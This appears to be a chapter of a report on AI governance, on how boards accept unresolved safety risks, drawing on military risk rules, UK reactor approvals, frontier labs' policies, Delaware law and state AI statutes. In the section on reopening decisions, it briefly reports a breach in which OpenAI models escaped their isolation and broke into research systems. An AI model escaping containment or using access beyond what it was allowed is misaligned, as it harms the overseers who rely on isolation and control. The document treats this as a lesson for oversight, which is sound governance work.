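Before a program exposes people, equipment or the environment to a known risk, an official with the authority to accept risks that serious must accept it. The manager who has to deliver an aircraft on time can't accept its worst hazards. An AI company could similarly let a product manager accept small risks and the chief executive larger ones, but reserve the largest for the board committee.

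The extract in AcqNotes' *Element 7 Accept Risk and Document* also requires a representative of the system's users to agree formally before anyone accepts a serious or high risk. Many of the people an AI model puts at risk are members of the public who never use it. An outside evaluator could partly fill this role if the committee had to answer the evaluator's objections in writing.

The system's weakness is that the risk rating determines who must accept the risk. In the standard's usual matrix, a hazard that could kill someone is rated high risk if its probability is "occasional", serious if "remote" and only medium if "improbable". A program manager who can get a deadly hazard rated "improbable" can accept it without asking anyone more senior. The Nimrod team rated an explosion "improbable" in the part of the aircraft that later caught fire.

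The risk rating also depends on the time period. The standard's example figures put the border between "remote" and "occasional" at 1 in 1,000 over a system's life. At 5 in 10,000 a year, Larch 2's risk would be remote over one year but occasional over three, when it would reach about 15 in 10,000. If a serious incident would kill 100 people, using the longer period would raise the rating from "serious" to "high" and move the decision to a more senior official. An AI company should fix the period in advance and send any risk that nobody can estimate straight to the board committee.

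### Two reactors approved with open issues

On December 14, 2011, Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation gave interim approval to two reactor designs that still had safety issues to resolve. Its *Interim Design Acceptance Confirmation for the UK EPR™ Reactor* (2011) lists 31 numbered issues with a design by the French companies EDF and Areva. Its *Interim Design Acceptance Confirmation for the AP1000® Reactor* (2011) lists 51 issues with Westinghouse's competing design.

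The UK nuclear regulator had been working toward a mid-2011 deadline set mainly by national energy policy. About halfway through, it became clear that some technical issues would have to wait until after the deadline, according to World Nuclear News' *Last stage of UK reactor licensing* (2011). AI companies with a launch date face similar pressure, but the regulator published the issues it had left open, some under blunt titles such as "Inadequate Substantiation of Human Based Safety Claims".

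Before giving interim approval, the regulator had to find the plan for resolving each issue credible. The approvals lasted ten years, but the regulator said it didn't intend to allow safety-related construction of the reactor and its surrounding buildings until the companies had resolved every issue.

EDF and Areva spent a year revising their safety documents and, in some areas, changing the design. The regulator published a letter each time it closed an issue. In December 2012 it closed 12 at once, leaving one open (Office for Nuclear Regulation, *Twelve more issues closed on UK EPR reactor design*, 2012). That last issue was the consolidated final submission, and the regulator gave final approval on December 13. The assessment, which began in 2007, had led to 82 design changes (Office for Nuclear Regulation, *Summary of the GDA Issue close-out assessment*, 2012).

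Westinghouse paused its work because it had no British customer, and the AP1000 didn't receive final approval until March 2017. The Environment Agency had given the design its own interim approval, and its *Supplement to the decision document AP1000* assessed the company's answers. The open issues endangered nobody in Britain during those five years, because nobody could build the reactor there.

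The main difference is that interim approval of a reactor allowed paperwork and planning to continue, whereas an AI launch exposes the public on the first day. A board could copy the British system by separating the permissions. It might let staff prepare the laboratory connections and sign contracts in January, but require a second vote before any customer can use the connections. The directors would have to resist the argument that the company has already spent too much to stop, and unlike the nuclear regulator, they work for the company that wants to proceed.

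### Who decides at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

At Anthropic, directors usually see the risk report after executives have approved it. Under version 3.4 of the company's policy, in force since July 2026, staff experts draft the report and collect criticism from colleagues. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do with the models. They send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to protect the company's mission.

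The report needs approval from the board and the trust only if "marginal risk analysis" plays a major role in the decision to proceed. This is the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the danger other developers' models already pose. Requiring approval here is sensible, because a company with careless enough competitors could use the argument to justify almost anything. But executives can accept an unresolved item without a directors' vote if they consider it tolerable for other reasons. The policy also doesn't specify who judges whether the argument played a major role.

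Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, suggested that Anthropic could require board approval before deploying models above a certain capability level. They thought this would burden the company relatively little and make it meaningfully more accountable.

The trust has more power over who sits on the board than over any one launch. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that it can appoint and remove four of the seven directors, while the founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three. The trust can also request an outside review of a risk report and approves the reviewers. Under the standard schedule, the reviewers receive the report within a week of when the board does and have 30 days to comment, so directors may discuss it before they know what the reviewers think. Anthropic hopes eventually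 to have the review finished first.

At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate decides whether a model is safe enough to release, after hearing advice from an internal group. The Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit foundation that controls the company can halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's safety thresholds. A 2025 agreement with California's attorney general made this power explicit.

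That is a stronger power over a single launch than Anthropic's policy ordinarily gives its directors. But OpenAI's committee has to act to stop a launch, which it wouldn't have to do if launches required its approval. If management mentions an unresolved item two days before a release and the committee can't meet for a week, the release can go ahead. The committee therefore depends heavily on early warning.

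Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial company's board, though the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, does not. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the committee in September. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4 percent in the next year and 15 percent in the next three. He called these figures subjective beliefs, and didn't think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. OpenAI's management therefore reports to at least one committee member who has published his own estimate and can ask how theirs differs.

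Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework assigns these decisions to internal bodies, such as its AGI Safety Council. When a model reaches a critical capability level, the appropriate body must find the safety case adequate before the model's general release. The framework doesn't require a vote by the independent directors of Alphabet, Google's parent company, who also oversee the company's search, advertising and cloud businesses.

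The White House accord will give board committees at all three companies the right to receive safety reports, but it doesn't require the committees' approval for a launch. A committee that wants a vote on launches will have to ask its board to change the rules.

### Directors' duties in Delaware

Directors also have a legal reason to want an accurate list of open risks. Anthropic, OpenAI's commercial company and Alphabet are all Delaware corporations, so their boards have the same duty to monitor that was at issue in the listeria and Boeing lawsuits. Shareholders can sue directors for making no good-faith effort to set up a reporting system, or for having one and consciously ignoring its warnings. Both claims require bad faith, so ordinary carelessness isn't enough, and most fail.

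In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), directors of Blue Bell Creameries, whose ice cream had caused a listeria outbreak, argued that the company's safety manuals and regular government inspections were evidence of board oversight. The Delaware Supreme Court disagreed, because nothing required management to bring food safety reports to the directors. By the same reasoning, an AI company can file every document that regulators require and still have a board that fails to oversee safety.

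The Boeing ruling (2021) allowed claims on both grounds. According to the shareholders, directors treated the first 737 MAX crash as a public relations problem and didn't seriously question the aircraft's safety until after the second. The directors in both cases settled before trial, Blue Bell's for $60 million and Boeing's for $237.5 million, with insurers paying the Boeing settlement.

A written list of unresolved risks is useful evidence against a claim that the board had no reporting system. But it can also support a claim that directors ignored a warning, because committee members can't later say they didn't know about the risks. Delaware shareholders with a proper purpose can inspect certain company records, and the shareholders in both cases used this right to build their complaints. A 2025 amendment narrowed the right mainly to formal records such as minutes and papers given to directors,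 which would include the Larch 2 statement.

Lawyers may therefore advise a company to keep such papers vague or discuss open risks only aloud. This does more harm than good. In *Marchand*, the board's minutes didn't mention food safety, and the court took this as a sign that directors hadn't discussed it. Vague papers also make it harder for directors to prevent the accident.

Directors protect themselves better by recording a response beside each item. An entry reading "January 30: committee refused laboratory connections until specialists have tested them" would help them defend a shareholder lawsuit. If four quarterly papers listed the same item as "open" with no decision, that would strengthen the shareholders' case.

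Delaware courts usually give directors wide freedom to take business risks. In 2009, one dismissed a claim that Citigroup's directors were liable for failing to monitor the bank's exposure to subprime mortgages. An informed decision to accept an unresolved risk is probably defensible even if it turns out badly. But directors can't knowingly approve breaking the law. California requires large developers to comply with their own published safety frameworks, so if the published framework promised to vet every business customer, admitting the 40 before vetting them could be illegal. The committee needs a lawyer to check this before it accepts the risk.

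### What regulators receive

Regulators mostly receive a company's reasons for thinking its safeguards are adequate. They learn less about what it couldn't show.

| Source | Argued | Compensated | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, in detail | Yes, in detail | Partly, through safety margins and the conditions that would undermine the case |
| California's SB 53 | In summary | In summary, plus reports of serious failures | No separate list required |
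| New York's RAISE Act | Mostly through the published framework and summaries | The same, plus reports of serious failures | No separate list required |
| UK committee's proposals | Probably | Probably | Depends on how Parliament writes the law |

The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers of the most capable models to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. A company that signs its safety chapter must decide in advance how much risk it will accept. It does this by defining measurable risk tiers, usually based on what a model can do, with a margin for errors in its tests and weaknesses in its safeguards. It also gives the EU's AI Office a model report, normally by the time of release, explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable and under what conditions that reasoning would no longer hold.

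That last requirement could reveal an unresolved item. For Larch 2, the company would have to write that its case no longer holds if users can connect the model to laboratory software. A regulator could then ask whether anyone had tested this. But the company still chooses its own tiers, and the public usually sees at most a summary.

California's SB 53 applies its main reporting duties to frontier developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

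*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes California's SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while giving government bodies the power to check their claims. A company could comply while saying little about what it can't estimate. But the law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a company that published "85% of risk is assured" about Larch 2 might have to defend that claim to the state's attorney general.

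New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, closely follows California's law but requires companies to report safety incidents within 72 hours. The legislature's original version would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amended law dropped that ban. A company could therefore launch a model with an unresolved item, and New York regulators might first learn of it from an incident report.

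Britain has no law specifically on frontier AI safety. On November 18, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps, including the "absence of safety-proof evidence before release", the lack of independent verification and the lack of a power to halt deployment. It also proposed considering a legal duty on developers to prevent harm.

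A rule requiring evidence of safety before release would force a company to present its argued risks, and probably the safeguards it relies on elsewhere. But if the law required only proof of safety, a company with an unresolved risk would have a strong reason to classify it as argued, much as the Nimrod team rated an open hazard "Tolerable". Parliament could reduce this temptation by also requiring developers to list what they couldn't show, and by allowing limited releases when that list isn't empty.

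The committee also challenged the idea that a board should settle these questions, writing that decisions about the risks society should accept "must ultimately rest with Government". Directors answer to shareholders, and in a public benefit corporation they must also consider other people's interests, but nobody outside the company elected them to accept a risk of mass casualties. Until a government sets a limit, a board can at least publish its own, so that the public and lawmakers can object.

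Meeting the existing rules doesn't make a risk acceptable. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) draws mainly on the EU code and also on SB 53, and METR warned that it doesn't believe the example reduces risks to acceptable levels. A company could still save work by preparing every filing from the same register it uses for the board. If a regulator's version lists fewer unresolved items than the board's, someone should have to explain why.

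### Redactions

There are good reasons to remove some details from a public report. For example, if the website's filter works badly in one language, naming that language would help attackers. Anthropic's policy allows redactions for reasons that include legal duties, trade secrets, public safety and privacy. The company must disclose that each redaction exists and aims to justify it briefly. At least 200 employees receive the complete report, which went to all staff with regular clearance until July 2026. California also lets companies redact, but they must describe the kind of material they removed, explain why and keep the complete version for five years.

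Removing a whole entry also misleads readers. If the website's company deleted one of its two unresolved items, readers would think it had only one. The company could instead keep the entry, its category and its contribution to the total risk, and remove only the detail that would help an attacker. The committee should receive the full version, along with a list of what the public version leaves out.

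### How dissent reaches the board

Executives who favor a launch may not pass on every objection. The New York Times reported that this had happened with internal warnings at OpenAI. On October 13, former OpenAI and Anthropic employees told members of Parliament that they had left over safety concerns, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

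Anthropic lets staff anonymously report possible violations of its policy to either the Responsible Scaling Officer or an executive who doesn't report to that officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a director. The board receives quarterly updates on all reports, including unsubstantiated ones, and is told promptly about any confirmed violation that creates a material safety risk. SB 53 requires large developers to have an anonymous reporting channel and to tell officers and directors, at least quarterly, what was reported and how they responded.

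These channels mainly suit complaints that somebody broke a rule or that a specific activity is dangerous. An engineer at the website's company might think the chance of another route to the model is 1 in 20, while management says 1 in 200. That engineer may have no violation to report. The company could let any member of the safety team attach a one-page dissent to the board statement, giving a different estimate and the reason for it. Management could reply to the dissent but not edit it.

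Managers may worry that directors will receive too many objections. The committee's secretary could group similar ones and list first those that would push the total risk over the board's limit, but directors should be able to read them all. Directors should also occasionally meet the safety team without executives present, because some people won't put a warning in writing.

### Events that reopen a decision

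When directors accept a risk, their acceptance covers only the product and conditions they considered. The US military likewise accepts risk for a particular system configuration and way of operating, and the responsible official must accept the risk again if accidents or user reports show that it differs from the earlier estimate.

Events elsewhere can also give reason to reopen a decision. After the Fukushima disaster of March 2011, the British regulator added an issue about the disaster's lessons to its lists for both reactor designs, though neither design had been involved. A recent AI example is the Hugging Face breach, in which OpenAI's models escaped their isolation and, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, also broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems. Any developer whose safety case relied on similar isolation had reason to reopen its claim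 about isolation immediately.

Anthropic publishes an extra risk analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model than those it has already analyzed. It also publishes one within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater misalignment or automated research risks than any it has analyzed publicly. The 30 days start when Anthropic makes that determination, so a slow investigation delays the analysis. A board can avoid this by setting its own deadline, counted from the first credible report.

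For Larch 2, the committee might record these triggers with its approval:

| Event | Immediate action | Committee decides within |
|---|---|---|
| Someone finds a route around the filter | Close the route, or take the model offline if that isn't possible | 2 days |
| The company retrains the model or gives it new tools | Keep the old version running until staff review the safety case | Before release |
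| A safeguard passes its expiry date without a new test | Close the website to new users | 7 days |
| A similar safeguard fails at another company | Test the website's version for the same weakness | 14 days |
| An outside reviewer's estimate puts the risk above the board's limit | Pause any expansion of the product | 14 days |

The committee should give the head of security authority to take the immediate actions without asking the chief executive. Restarting the product should require the committee's approval, so it stays off if the directors can't meet in time.
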